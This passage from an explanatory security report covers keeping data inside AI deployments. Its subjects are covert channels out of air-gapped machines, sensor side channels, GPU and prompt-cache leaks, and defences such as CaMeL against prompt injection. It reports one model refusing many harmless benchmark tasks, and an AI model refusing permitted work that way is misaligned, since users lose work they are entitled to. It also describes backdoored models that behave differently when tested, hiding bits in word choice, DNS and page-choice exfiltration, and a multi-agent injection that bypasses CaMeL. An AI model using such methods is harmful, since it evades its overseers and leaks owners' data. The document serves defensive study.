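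Even the best-scoring model, at 89%, gets about one pair in nine the wrong way round. A backdoor that relied on this judgment would sometimes reveal itself in a test and sometimes stay inactive in real use, so a date would be a more reliable trigger for a spy. The models were also answering a direct question. *EvalDetectBench* does not measure whether they would make this judgment unprompted and act on it.

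### Headphones, motion sensors and Wi-Fi

A device may be able to detect more than its list of sensors suggests. The evolved radio surprised its designer, but the effects below follow from familiar physics, and someone has to write software to exploit them.

In a loudspeaker, an electric current moves a coil in a magnetic field, and the coil moves a membrane that makes sound. A common type of microphone uses the same parts in reverse, so sound moves the membrane and the coil produces a current. Headphones, which are small loudspeakers, can therefore also work as a microphone. Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *SPEAKE(a)R* that the audio chips in many PCs let software switch a headphone socket from output to input. Malware could use this to record a room through the headphones of a computer that has no microphone.

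Guri and colleagues tested the quality by playing recorded sentences at high volume and picking them up with headphones and with an ordinary microphone. On a distortion scale where higher is better, the headphones scored 3.7 decibels at one metre and the microphone 8.7. At nine metres both did badly, at −4.3 and −3.8. They concluded that headphones can pick up reasonably intelligible speech from a few metres away, but they based this on signal measurements, not on how many words a listener understood. The method fails with most desktop loudspeakers because their built-in amplifier lets the signal through in only one direction. A firm that removes the microphone from a computer for confidential work should unplug the headphones too.

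A phone's accelerometer detects movement so that, for example, the screen can rotate when the user turns the phone. When the phone plays a voice, its speaker slightly shakes the case, and the accelerometer records the shaking. *Motion Sensor-based Privacy Attack on Smartphones* (2019) notes that most phones let any app read this sensor without asking permission, although apps need permission to use the microphone.

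*EarSpy* (2022) extended the attack to the small speaker that people hold to their ear during a call. Software used the vibrations to identify the gender of the person talking with 98% accuracy and the person's identity with 92%. Guessing would get the gender right about half the time, while the chance of guessing the person depends on how many voices there are to choose from. A newer phone with stereo speakers produced noticeably stronger vibrations than an older model from the same maker.

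These two scores measure how well the attacks identify who is talking. Recovering words is harder because a sensor that takes 400 readings a second can directly record vibrations only up to 200 hertz, and many of the differences between consonants are far above that. *AccEar* (2022) nevertheless reconstructed audio from accelerometer data and reported high accuracy across several phones and users. All three attacks pick up sound from the phone's own speaker, so they could expose a voice message or the other person on a call, but not two people talking in person near a silent phone.

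Wi-Fi can reveal people who aren't using any device. The human body reflects and absorbs radio waves, so a person who walks through a room changes how the signals spread. Modern routers aim their signals at each laptop or phone, using reports in which the device sends back measurements of how the signal arrived. *Wi-BFI* (2023) presents a tool that captures and decodes these reports from ordinary commercial equipment.

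The reports travel unencrypted, and *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) describes earlier work that used them to identify users, recognise gestures and locate people precisely. An eavesdropper has to be within radio range. The patterns also depend on the room and the equipment, so software trained in one office may do worse in another. Less detailed reports would hide some of this information, but they often weaken the connection and don't guarantee privacy. The 2025 paper proposes a way to disguise the reports with a mathematical guarantee of privacy while keeping the connection fast.

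An AI model wouldn't normally receive any of this. Wi-Fi reports stay in the networking hardware, and a headphone socket remains an output until some program changes it. But an agent with permission to run commands could make that change itself, so a firm that wants to know what an agent can sense has to consider everything the computer can do, including beyond the sensors the firm has switched on for the agent.

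### How far a withheld fact stays secret

The studies of text give the strongest evidence that a system can infer withheld facts when those facts are common and the person has written a lot. Unusual facts are much harder to infer with confidence. Suppose 10 of a firm's 1,000 employees are secretly looking for other jobs, and an assistant with access to their mail judges each employee correctly 90% of the time. It will flag 9 of the 10, but also 99 of the other 990, so only about 8% of the people it flags will be job-hunting.

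Whether the secret is safe depends on who wants it. A rival recruiter would find a list of 108 names useful if it included nearly everyone worth calling. A manager who used the same list to decide on promotions would treat 99 people unfairly, and none of them would know why. A high error rate therefore gives the firm's secret some protection but creates a new danger for the staff.

Additional inputs shrink the list. If the assistant also checked calendars, and that check was just as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, 8 of the 10 job-hunters and about 10 other people would remain, so nearly half the names would be right. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because someone who mentions a recruiter in an email for reasons other than job-hunting may also have a meeting with one in their calendar. Still, an office assistant has far more information about each person than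 the 11 comments per person that GPT-4 had in 2023.

A firm can measure this for its own files. It can pick a fact that it knows but has withheld from the assistant, such as which employees were on sick leave last year, and ask the model to guess it from the material the assistant will have. It should then ask again with only the staff list. If the guesses are no better with the files than with the staff list alone, withholding the fact has worked, at least against that model. If they are much better, the firm has to remove more of the files or treat the fact as something the assistant knows.

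## Whether disconnecting a system keeps information in

A firm that doesn't trust its AI assistant with the internet can run it on a computer with no network connection. This air gap prevents many of the leaks described so far. A backdoored agent on such a machine cannot upload a password, and a stranger cannot email it instructions. But the radio waves, sound, heat and light the computer gives off can still carry information out, and people still bring data to it and take its answers away.

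### Machines that broadcast by accident

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy enciphered teletype messages with a Bell Telephone device called the 131-B2 mixer. In 1943 a researcher was testing one in a Bell laboratory when he noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab showed a spike each time the machine advanced a step. He could read the original message from the spikes.

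According to *TEMPEST*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency, the Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit the spikes in the field. So Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet (24 metres) from one of the Corps' cipher centres. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text.

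Bell suggested three remedies that engineers still use. Shielding encloses the machine in metal, filtering blocks stray signals on power and data lines, and masking hides the real signal among others. The Signal Corps rejected Bell's shielded mixer because the enclosure trapped heat and made the controls hard to reach. Instead, it told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around each centre. After the war almost everyone forgot the problem. The CIA rediscovered it in 1951, when it read plain text from the same type of mixer a quarter of a mile down the signal line.

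New rules then required stations to control 200 feet (61 metres) in every direction, run at least ten teletypewriters at once as masking, or get a waiver. According to the NSA history, the distance was arbitrary. Officials chose it because it was the largest distance most stations could control, although they also thought interception from that far away would be very difficult.

Every other cipher machine the Americans examined also radiated. Engineers modified teletypewriters to emit one spike per character instead of five, but the spike's size still varied with the character, so analysts could read it. A microphone in the same room, or a telephone left off the hook, could also pick up enough machine noise to reveal the text, and ordinary acoustic tiles made this easier by reducing echoes. TEMPEST was the cover name for all these accidental signals.

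*Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (van Eck, 1985), by an engineer at the Dutch post and telephone service, showed that an ordinary television set could pick up the radiation from a computer screen and display a copy of the picture. Civilian organisations had assumed that only professionals with sophisticated equipment could do this. The signal that drew the picture on a computer screen of that period closely resembled a television broadcast, so the television needed only about $15 of extra electronics to supply the timing signals that kept the picture steady.

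Van Eck got a clear picture of what was on a screen from about 50 metres away when the screen had a plastic case, and from about 10 metres when the case was metal. He estimated that better conditions would extend these distances to about 1 kilometre for plastic and 200 metres for metal. In February 1985, he and the BBC parked a van with a 10-metre mast in London and read screens inside buildings. Many people watched them in daylight, but nobody asked what they were doing. Van Eck also found that other terminals in the same room did not hide a terminal's signal, because each radiated most strongly at its own frequencies. That casts some doubt on the old rule about running ten teletypewriters, at least for screens.

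Spies may have benefited from such signals more often than the public record shows. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* notes that there are few published cases in which an attacker gained anything in practice, and gives the example of eavesdropping on field telephones in the First World War. The NSA history includes suggestive stories. In one, an American officer in 1962 found a hidden antenna at a Japanese hospital across the street from his cipher centre, and it was gone by the next day.

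### Making a computer transmit on purpose

TEMPEST eavesdroppers and the researchers who used an antenna to identify a model's design relied on side channels, so they could use only what the machine happened to emit. Malware can create a covert channel by controlling what the machine emits. Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have produced much of the published work on such channels.

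In *RAMBO*, Guri (2024) used a computer's memory as a radio transmitter. Moving data between the processor and the memory chips causes rapid changes in electric current, which produce weak radio waves. Malware can signal by alternating between memory activity and pauses, and a nearby receiver can record the pattern. The signal reached 3 metres at 1,000 bits per second. At about 100 bits per second it reached 7 metres, without errors on any of the three PCs he tested.

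Computers can also send data using sound too high for people to hear. In 2013, Hanspach linked two laptops 19 metres apart at 20 bits per second, according to *PowerHammer* (2018). Guri (2025), in *SmartAttack*, used a smartwatch as the receiver because an employee might wear one all day at a secure desk. The watch received up to 50 bits per second from more than 6 metres away, but the wearer's body could block the signal.

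Heat carries data much more slowly. In *BitWhisper* (Guri, 2015), one computer changed its temperature and the built-in sensors of the computer beside it detected the change. Light can travel much farther. *BeatCoin* (Guri, 2018) discusses signals from the infrared lamps of security cameras, which can reach hundreds of metres if the attacker controls the cameras.

The newest channel uses a computer's control over its USB ports. In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) showed that malware with administrator rights can send signals by making a connected phone start or stop charging, or a mouse visibly switch on or off. An app on the phone can record the changes, or a camera can film the mouse. The researchers also received a radio signal, but only with an antenna touching the USB cable. They compare their channel with earlier ones, including MAGNETO, in which a phone's magnetic sensor detects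 changes in the field around a computer's processor.

| Channel | Measured rate | Distance | What the attacker must already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory chips | 1,000 bits per second at 3 m, 100 at 7 m | 3 to 7 m | Malware on the computer and a radio receiver within range |
| Inaudible sound to a smartwatch | Up to 50 bits per second | Over 6 m | Malware on the computer and on the watch |
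| Magnetic field from the processor | Up to 5 bits per second | A nearby phone | Malware on the computer and control of the phone |
| Visible state of a USB mouse | 1 bit per second | Line of sight | Administrator rights on the computer and a view of the mouse |
| Charging state of a phone | 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second | A phone plugged into the computer | Administrator rights on the computer, and an app on the phone or a view of its charging symbol |
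| Heat | 1 to 8 bits per hour | Up to 40 cm | Malware on both computers |

The next table gives transmission times at these rates for the same message sizes as before. The last column is for an assistant that transcribes the speech and sends only the text.

| Channel and rate | 256-bit key | Page of text | Hour of compressed speech | The same hour as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, 1,000 bits per second | 0.3 seconds | 24 seconds | 8 hours | 7 minutes |
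| Sound, 50 bits per second | 5 seconds | 8 minutes | 6.7 days | 2.4 hours |
| Magnetic field, 5 bits per second | 51 seconds | 80 minutes | 67 days | 24 hours |
| USB mouse, 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 333 days | 5 days |
| Charging phone, 0.2 bits per second | 21 minutes | 33 hours | 4.6 years | 25 days |
| Heat, 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 125 days | 411 years | 6 years |

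Real transmissions would take longer because of errors and extra bits for synchronisation. At the memory-chip signal's highest speed, 2% to 4% of bits were wrong at 3 metres, so a 256-bit key would arrive with about five to ten errors. An attacker would have to resend the key or add error correction.

The smartwatch results are less certain than they look. Except where the signal failed completely, every error rate Guri reports is zero or a multiple of about 4.2%, which is one in 24. This suggests that each test used a message of only about 24 bits. A channel that got 5% of its bits wrong would still deliver all 24 correctly 29% of the time (0.95^24).

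The USB channel is also easy to notice, because the mouse keeps switching off. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may have to wait until nobody is at the desk. The computer may also display or log a notification each time the device changes state.

### How real intruders cross the gap

All of these attacks start with malware on the isolated computer. If the malware arrives on a USB drive, the same drive can usually take the secrets out.

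Guri gives the example of a bitcoin owner who keeps the private key on an offline computer. To make a payment, the owner takes the transaction to that computer on a USB drive, signs it with the key, and carries the signed version back to an online computer. Malware can hide the 256-bit key on the drive, so it doesn't need to transmit the key by radio or sound. Physical channels like these are useful mainly when no drive leaves the site, or when the attacker can't wait for the next one.

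Real attackers seem to prefer USB drives. The security company ESET (2021) reviewed the 17 toolkits then known to target air-gapped networks and found that all were designed for espionage and used USB drives to move data across the gap. It found no confirmed or suspected case of covert transmission by radio, sound, heat or light.

Most of the toolkits let the attacker work remotely. Malware on an internet-connected office computer infected drives that people plugged into it. When a drive came back from the isolated network, the malware collected the data it carried. In rarer cases, the attackers apparently had someone on site to handle the drive. About half of the toolkits could only send data out, so their operators couldn't send new commands to malware inside the isolated network.

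This is good evidence about the 17 toolkits, because analysts had samples of most of them and would probably have noticed code for sending radio signals. For three, ESET had only leaked documents. The evidence is much weaker for toolkits that nobody has found. Security companies often discover malware through reports from their customers' computers, and disconnected machines don't send these reports. Several of the toolkits operated for years before anyone exposed them. Covert physical channels have allegedly been seen in real attacks, but ESET knew of no peer-reviewed public analysis of such a case.

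Later cases follow the same pattern. Guri notes that in August 2023, researchers at the security company Kaspersky blamed the espionage group APT31 for malware that reached isolated networks on infected USB drives. Another group, GoldenJackal, also used USB drives to steal data from European governments' air-gapped systems on at least three occasions, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*.

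ESET advises defenders to block the methods that known malware uses before exotic ones. For an ordinary firm with an offline assistant, that means controlling USB drives before buying shielding. An embassy has more reason to consider both, because a foreign intelligence service could rent the flat next door.

### Drives and one-way links

A firm can disable most USB ports, accept only drives it has registered, and stop programs from starting directly from a drive. It can also have staff copy files through a separate computer that checks them first. Updates help too, since over 75% of the toolkits in ESET's review relied on malicious shortcut files or on a Windows feature that starts programs automatically. Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcut files in the decade before the review. But someone has to bring each update to a disconnected computer, often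 on a drive. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas warned in a company statement that an air gap is "not a silver bullet" against outdated systems and careless employees.

A one-way link, also called a data diode, can replace many of those trips. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at the sending end and only a light detector at the receiving end, so malware at the receiving end cannot send anything back through the fibre. An ordinary network connection is harder to secure because the receiver confirms each piece of data it gets, and malware could hide a message in the timing of those confirmations. A one-way link carries no confirmations, so the sender cannot know whether the data arrived and usually repeats it or adds error correction.

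To keep secrets in, a firm points a one-way link towards the AI system. New documents and updates can then enter, but nothing can return by the same route. Industrial plants sometimes point their links outwards instead, so that engineers can read the instruments from outside but nobody can send commands in.

A link that only carries data inward can still deliver a document containing planted instructions, and the assistant might follow them. It couldn't send the firm's files out, but it could delete them or give its users false answers.

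### Shields, zones and missing speakers

The NSA's old 200-foot zone is several times wider than the range of most channels in the table. It would stop someone outside the fence from receiving the memory-chip signal with the equipment Guri tested, but a watch or phone that an employee brings inside could still pick up a signal, as could a distant camera with a clear view of a flashing light.

Secure sites therefore often ban personal devices. Guri notes that such bans are hard to enforce and can hinder people's work. He also suggests removing the microphones and speakers from sensitive computers, which he calls "audio-gapping". A meeting-room assistant needs its microphone but can usually work without a speaker. If a firm removes the speaker, along with the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth hardware, the assistant can still pick up the meeting but cannot send ultrasonic signals to a nearby watch.

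Some other defences against sound have drawbacks. A device that drowns out ultrasound could disturb medical and industrial sensors. Ultrasound detectors can raise false alarms, because motion sensors and factory machines produce ultrasound too. Software that filters the computer's audio would avoid much of this trouble, but malware with full control of the machine might be able to switch it off.

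Shielding works against radio, but it is expensive and hard to do well. Van Eck pointed out that a shielded screen must still be visible, its cables must pass through the metal, and it usually needs ventilation. He expected the necessary measures to double or even triple the price of a terminal. An AI server has no screen, but it produces a lot of heat and needs thick power cables, so its shielding needs openings too. Thin metal that blocks radio does little to stop a slowly changing magnetic field, so a shielded room still needs rules about phones.

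The USB channel has cheaper remedies. A firm can forbid staff to charge phones from sensitive computers, and it can monitor the log for devices that repeatedly switch on and off.

### What leaves with the reader

An offline assistant is useful only if someone reads its answers. A person who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 200 bits of text per second, counting six bytes a word. Radio is the only faster channel in the tables. The reader won't remember every word, but printing the answer or copying it to a drive preserves all of it.

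Most leaks of this kind would be accidents. Suppose an offline assistant can read a firm's staff records, and a project manager asks it why a delivery is late. It replies that the lead engineer is having chemotherapy, and the manager pastes the explanation into a letter to the customer. The assistant stayed offline, but the customer now knows about the engineer's illness. To prevent this, the firm has to control which records the assistant can use for each reader, or have someone check the answers before they leave the firm.

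A model with a backdoor could also hide a message in its wording. By choosing between two synonyms in each sentence, it could send one bit per sentence. A page of 30 sentences could then carry 30 bits, and a 256-bit key would need about nine pages. The recipient would have to know the code and obtain the text, which would be easy if the firm published it. A person who rewrote the report in their own words would probably destroy the message.

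An air gap around a coding assistant does not remove the danger of backdoored code, because people are less likely to rewrite code. The firm still has to examine the code before installing it on a connected server.

An AI agent that can run commands on an offline computer could in principle also use some of the physical channels. The memory-chip signal needs no added hardware in the computer, which somewhat supports the containment theorists' speculation that an AI could make ordinary components act as radios. However, the signal is useless unless a nearby receiver records it. A spy who planted a backdoored model could place one there, but an AI system acting on its own would first have to infect a watch or phone, or persuade someone to help.

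### Leaks between users of the same chip

Information can also leak between users of the same machine without crossing an air gap. Two departments might share an offline server, or two companies might rent parts of the same computer in a data centre.

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws in ordinary processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and starts running them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker's program can time its own memory requests to detect those traces and work out secrets it has no permission to read.

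In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some graphics processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. Graphics processors have a small, fast memory where a program keeps its intermediate results. The affected chips did not clear this memory between programs, so the next program could read what the last one had left there.

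Sorensen and Khlaaf used data left in a graphics chip's memory to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user on the same machine. On one AMD card, they could collect about 181 megabytes for each question to a model with 7 billion weights. The attacker had to be able to run a program on that machine, so the flaw could not be used directly over the internet. Nvidia's chips, which ran most AI in data centres, did not have the flaw. The affected makers released or planned fixes, but an M2 MacBook Air was still vulnerable when the researchers published.

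Clearing the chip's memory doesn't remove every trace of another user, because AI services also share stored calculations. When many requests begin with the same text, a provider can process that text once and reuse the result, so later replies come faster. If customers share this store, one of them can test a guess at another's prompt by sending it and seeing whether the reply is unusually fast. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford University detected sharing between customers at seven providers.

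This method is best for confirming a guess. A competitor could test whether someone had recently submitted a particular known document, but would struggle to discover a long, unfamiliar one. Providers can prevent such tests by keeping a separate store for each customer, though this means repeating some calculations. A firm can do the same on its own offline server by giving each department a separate store and clearing the chip's memory between jobs. If that is not secure enough, the departments need separate machines.

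## Limiting what a connected system can reach and send

An assistant that answers email has to stay online, so most firms need protection that works while the connection is open. They can limit what the assistant reads, where it sends data, who can read that data while the model processes it, and who may receive the results. Each limit makes the assistant less useful, more expensive or both.

### Giving the assistant less to leak

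Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task requires. When a user asks the meeting-room assistant to summarise Tuesday's meeting, the surrounding software can let it open Tuesday's transcript and nothing else. If a planted email then makes the model try to open the salary file, the software blocks it. The software would also block a model with a backdoor from opening the file, because the check runs outside the model and doesn't depend on its weights.

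*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test of such limits against a model that an attacker fully controls. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks with planted attacks. After the agent's first legitimate action, the researchers inserted the attacker's command themselves, so the result depended on the limits rather than the model's resistance. Of 18 problem cases, 14 involved attacks that used the same type of action as the user's task. For example, a rule that lets an assistant send the emails its task requires also lets it send the attacker's email.

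The limits lowered task completion by 13.9 percentage points in a strict version and 8.6 in an interactive one. Some loss is hard to avoid. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses safer designs from researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that deliberately stop agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks, so a firm that bought a general assistant would get a narrower one.

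### Restricting where data can go

An egress filter sits between the assistant and the internet and allows connections only to approved addresses. It would stop a backdoored model from uploading passwords to an unknown storage site, and it would also stop a software library from sending crash reports to its author.

The filter also has to cover name look-ups. Before a computer contacts a website, it sends the site's name to a name server to get the numerical address, and the request can be forwarded to whoever runs that site's domain. Malware can put a secret as long as a 256-bit encryption key into a single name. The look-up then delivers the secret even if the filter blocks the connection itself. A firm can prevent this by having its own name server look up only approved sites.

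Leaks through approved sites are harder to prevent. In the EchoLeak attack, data left Microsoft's Copilot through a Teams service on the approved list. Even if the assistant is allowed to fetch only fixed pages, it can encode a message in its choice of pages. With 1,024 approved pages, each visit can carry 10 bits, so 26 visits are enough for a 256-bit key. The recipient would need to see the visits, as the owner of the sites could.

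A firm can look for such patterns in its logs. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA and eight other agencies, recommends recording how much data leaves each machine and under whose identity, and scanning prompts and answers for sensitive material. A scanner can recognise a card number but may miss a secret that the model has paraphrased.

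The list of approved addresses takes work to maintain. An assistant that can reach only 50 sites can't read a new client's website until someone adds it, and staff who find this annoying may paste confidential text into a public chatbot instead.

### Keeping the host from reading the data

Neither of these measures prevents the maker of a hosted model from reading users' prompts. A firm can prevent this by running an open-weight model on its own servers, provided that the surrounding software sends nothing out. CISA advises infrastructure operators to ask whether a product can run on their premises or without a continuous connection to the vendor's cloud. A firm that runs its own model has to buy the hardware, fix security flaws itself and do without models available only as a hosted service.

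Confidential computing is for firms that want to use someone else's computer without letting its operator read their data. In a typical arrangement:

1. The processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on the host, with a key that never leaves the chip. The operator of the host can see only encrypted data.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software in the virtual machine and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer installed.
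3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the user's request so that only that virtual machine can read it.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that need a larger model than an iPhone or Mac can run. It has five requirements, which VentureBeat's *Apple's PCC an ambitious attempt at AI privacy revolution* summarises:

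- The service uses personal data only to answer the request and does not keep it.
- Technical measures enforce the privacy guarantees, without relying on outside components.
- Apple's staff have no special access that could bypass the protections, even during an incident.
- An attacker cannot single out one user without a broad attack on the whole system that others could detect.
- Security researchers can check the system for themselves.

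To meet the third requirement, Apple left out the remote access and debugging tools that engineers normally use to repair a server, according to an announcement quoted by Gruber (2024). Their absence presumably makes faults harder to diagnose.

The service first ran only on Apple's own chips in its own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension to Google's data centres, with Nvidia graphics processors and Intel processors that support confidential computing. Apple does not rely on confidential computing alone, partly because of side-channel attacks. It keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the service. For components that could expose user data, it requires proof from at least two independent vendors of what software is running, so a single dishonest or hacked vendor could not vouch for a false version. Apple planned to phase in the full protections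 during a summer preview.

The user still depends on Apple, which decides what software its devices will trust. To address this, Apple publishes the software for inspection and pays people who find flaws. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs the attacker's code with any permissions, and $250,000 for one that exposes a user's request data. If a government secretly ordered Apple to copy prompts, Apple would have to approve altered software, and researchers might notice the change. This protects users better than a privacy policy does, but only if someone examines each new version closely.

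Trail of Bits considered Apple's design far better than many others, but its *PCC* (2024) pointed out that the promise to keep no data can hold only when the service uses the data to answer requests. A model trained on the data would retain some of it. Confidential computing also does not protect against prompt injection. A protected machine will carry out a planted instruction and send the result wherever its software allows.

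### Tracking where data came from

An information-flow design attaches labels to data and blocks an action that the labels do not permit. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies this idea to AI agents. It uses two models, a planner that receives only the user's request and a reader that processes outside text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder:

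1. The planner writes a short program that fetches the email, asks the reader for Bob's address, and sends the reminder to it.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and labels it untrusted.
3. The reader finds an address in the email, and the interpreter gives the address the same label because of where it came from.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks whether the address is one the user already trusts. If it isn't, the software can ask the user to approve the message.

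Instructions planted in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planner never receives them. They could still cause the model that reads the email to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023 without noticing this problem, which CaMeL's labels solve.

The labels also record who may read each piece of data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how to combine labels in FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Likewise, anything derived from untrusted text is untrusted.

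CaMeL checks each action just before carrying it out, so it may detect a forbidden step only after carrying out all the earlier ones. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the entire program before it runs. It turns the program into a map of the states it could pass through and tests every path against the rules. It can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as an example and tries again. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject a safe program.

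### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL, in its original evaluation, stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found a way around CaMeL when several agents work together, even if each agent uses it.

Researchers asked a group of agents to send Julie a summary of some job applications over Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider. One agent fetched the records and a coordinating agent had them summarised, but neither agent's planner read the planted text. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so its planner read the planted instruction and added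 a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this with multi-CaMeL, which gives agents two separate channels for communicating with each other. One carries instructions, and the interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of it. The other carries data, which the receiving planner cannot read.

To measure the effect, they divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of agents. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models and also tested 97 ordinary tasks without an attack.

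| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no CaMeL / CaMeL / multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL / CaMeL / multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0% / 0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0% / 0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |

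On average across the models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with it, and none with multi-CaMeL. Claude Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. Of the 45 tasks left after excluding refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either CaMeL or multi-CaMeL.

GPT-5.5's results on this benchmark are not a good reason to leave CaMeL out, even though the model resisted every attack without help and CaMeL only made it less useful. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested. Even after 949 failed attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4%. Multi-CaMeL's record of zero successful attacks is more reassuring because there is also an argument that planted text cannot add steps to the program,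 whichever model the firm uses.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to write the whole program before seeing any data. For example, it can't know what steps to write when asked to do whatever is due today on a to-do list. Stronger models generally lost fewer tasks. On a second benchmark, 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment, GPT-5.5's completion rate fell only from 87.5% to 79.5% with multi-CaMeL, though Claude Fable 5's fell from 88.4% to 67.9%.

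In these experiments, Peters-Gill and colleagues enforced only the separation of instructions from data. They set no rules about who may receive what, so their scores do not reflect how much such rules can reduce task completion, which can be a lot. *SPA* (2026) reports that enforcing information-flow rules reduced successful attacks from at most 0.4% to zero, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The system rejected about 53% of runs, usually because a plan would have used untrusted output in a sensitive action. FIDES had better results. With rules in force, it stopped every attack in AgentDojo, and with GPT-4o it completed 8% more tasks on average than a simpler planner.

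Results also depend on who runs the test. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the researchers' own system, SecureClaw, completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test and had an interest in a favourable comparison. On the other hand, Ilia Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and multi-CaMeL.

The amount of processing these designs need varies even more. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a CaMeL design processed 1.88 times as much text as an unprotected agent. It reports 29.6 times as much for a FIDES design, which resent the full history to the planner at every step.

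### Leaks that labels miss

A program can reveal a secret by which permitted action it takes. Suppose a planner writes a program that books a large conference room if the meeting notes mention a merger and a small one otherwise. A hotel that knew this rule could learn about the merger from the booking without ever receiving the notes. Planted text can also influence such a choice if the program already contains both options. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that CaMeL's interpreter can miss the connection between a value and the condition that determined it.

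Labels are hard to maintain when a model rewrites information. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that tracking must account for changes in wording, the influence of data on decisions, and anything an agent remembers between sessions. In their tests, their tool does this better than a FIDES-style tracker. However, it works after the event, so it can help explain a leak but not prevent it.

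CaMeL also trusts the user's first request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies this as a gap, along with manipulated answers and side channels. A user who pastes a stranger's email into the chat window gives the planner text it was never supposed to read.

A backdoored planner is a further problem because CaMeLoT treats the text that the planner writes into the program as trusted. If the planner wrote in a spy's email address, a rule that only checks whether the recipient is trusted would let the message through. A rule that checks whether the recipient may read the attached file would still block it. To guard against hidden behaviour in the weights, a firm therefore needs to label its confidential files as well as its incoming mail.

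### Separate networks and switches for robots

A firm can put its robots on a network with no route to its office computers and let the robots reach only approved outside addresses. An intruder who takes over a robot then can't use it to reach the office files. The firm can also block the robots' connection to their maker, or allow it only during updates.

Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026) recommends this separation, along with monitoring for telemetry sent to foreign addresses and a plan for removing every robot in an emergency. Buyers should also ask what data the robot collects, where it goes and how updates work. Recorded Future sells threat monitoring, and a caption in the report overstates how certain it is that Unitree's G1 sends out audio and video. The advice does not depend on that claim and would make sense even if the robot sent only battery readings.

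Blocking a robot's connection may disable voice chat, remote support and security updates. A separate network can't stop an attacker who reaches the robot directly by Bluetooth, and a robot with its own mobile connection can bypass the firm's network. The emergency plan also requires a factory that relies on 100 robots to keep people who can do the robots' work.

A hardware switch cuts the power or signal to a camera or microphone, so software cannot turn the sensor back on, whether it belongs to the maker, an intruder or an AI agent. A mute button on a screen gives less protection because it depends on a program to stop using the microphone. A lens cover is cheaper than a hardware switch and easy to check from across the room.

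An off switch for cameras and microphones works only if someone remembers to use it. A delivery robot may need its cameras to avoid people, and one that takes spoken orders needs a microphone. Other sensors also keep running when these are off, so a laser scanner can still map the room, and some loudspeakers can work as microphones.

### Read-only connections to industrial plant

Operational technology means the computers that control physical processes, such as those in a power station or a waterworks. Data leaked from these computers can help someone plan an attack, and a bad command can injure people. CISA and its partner agencies therefore recommend sending data out to the AI system without giving that system a lasting connection into the plant.

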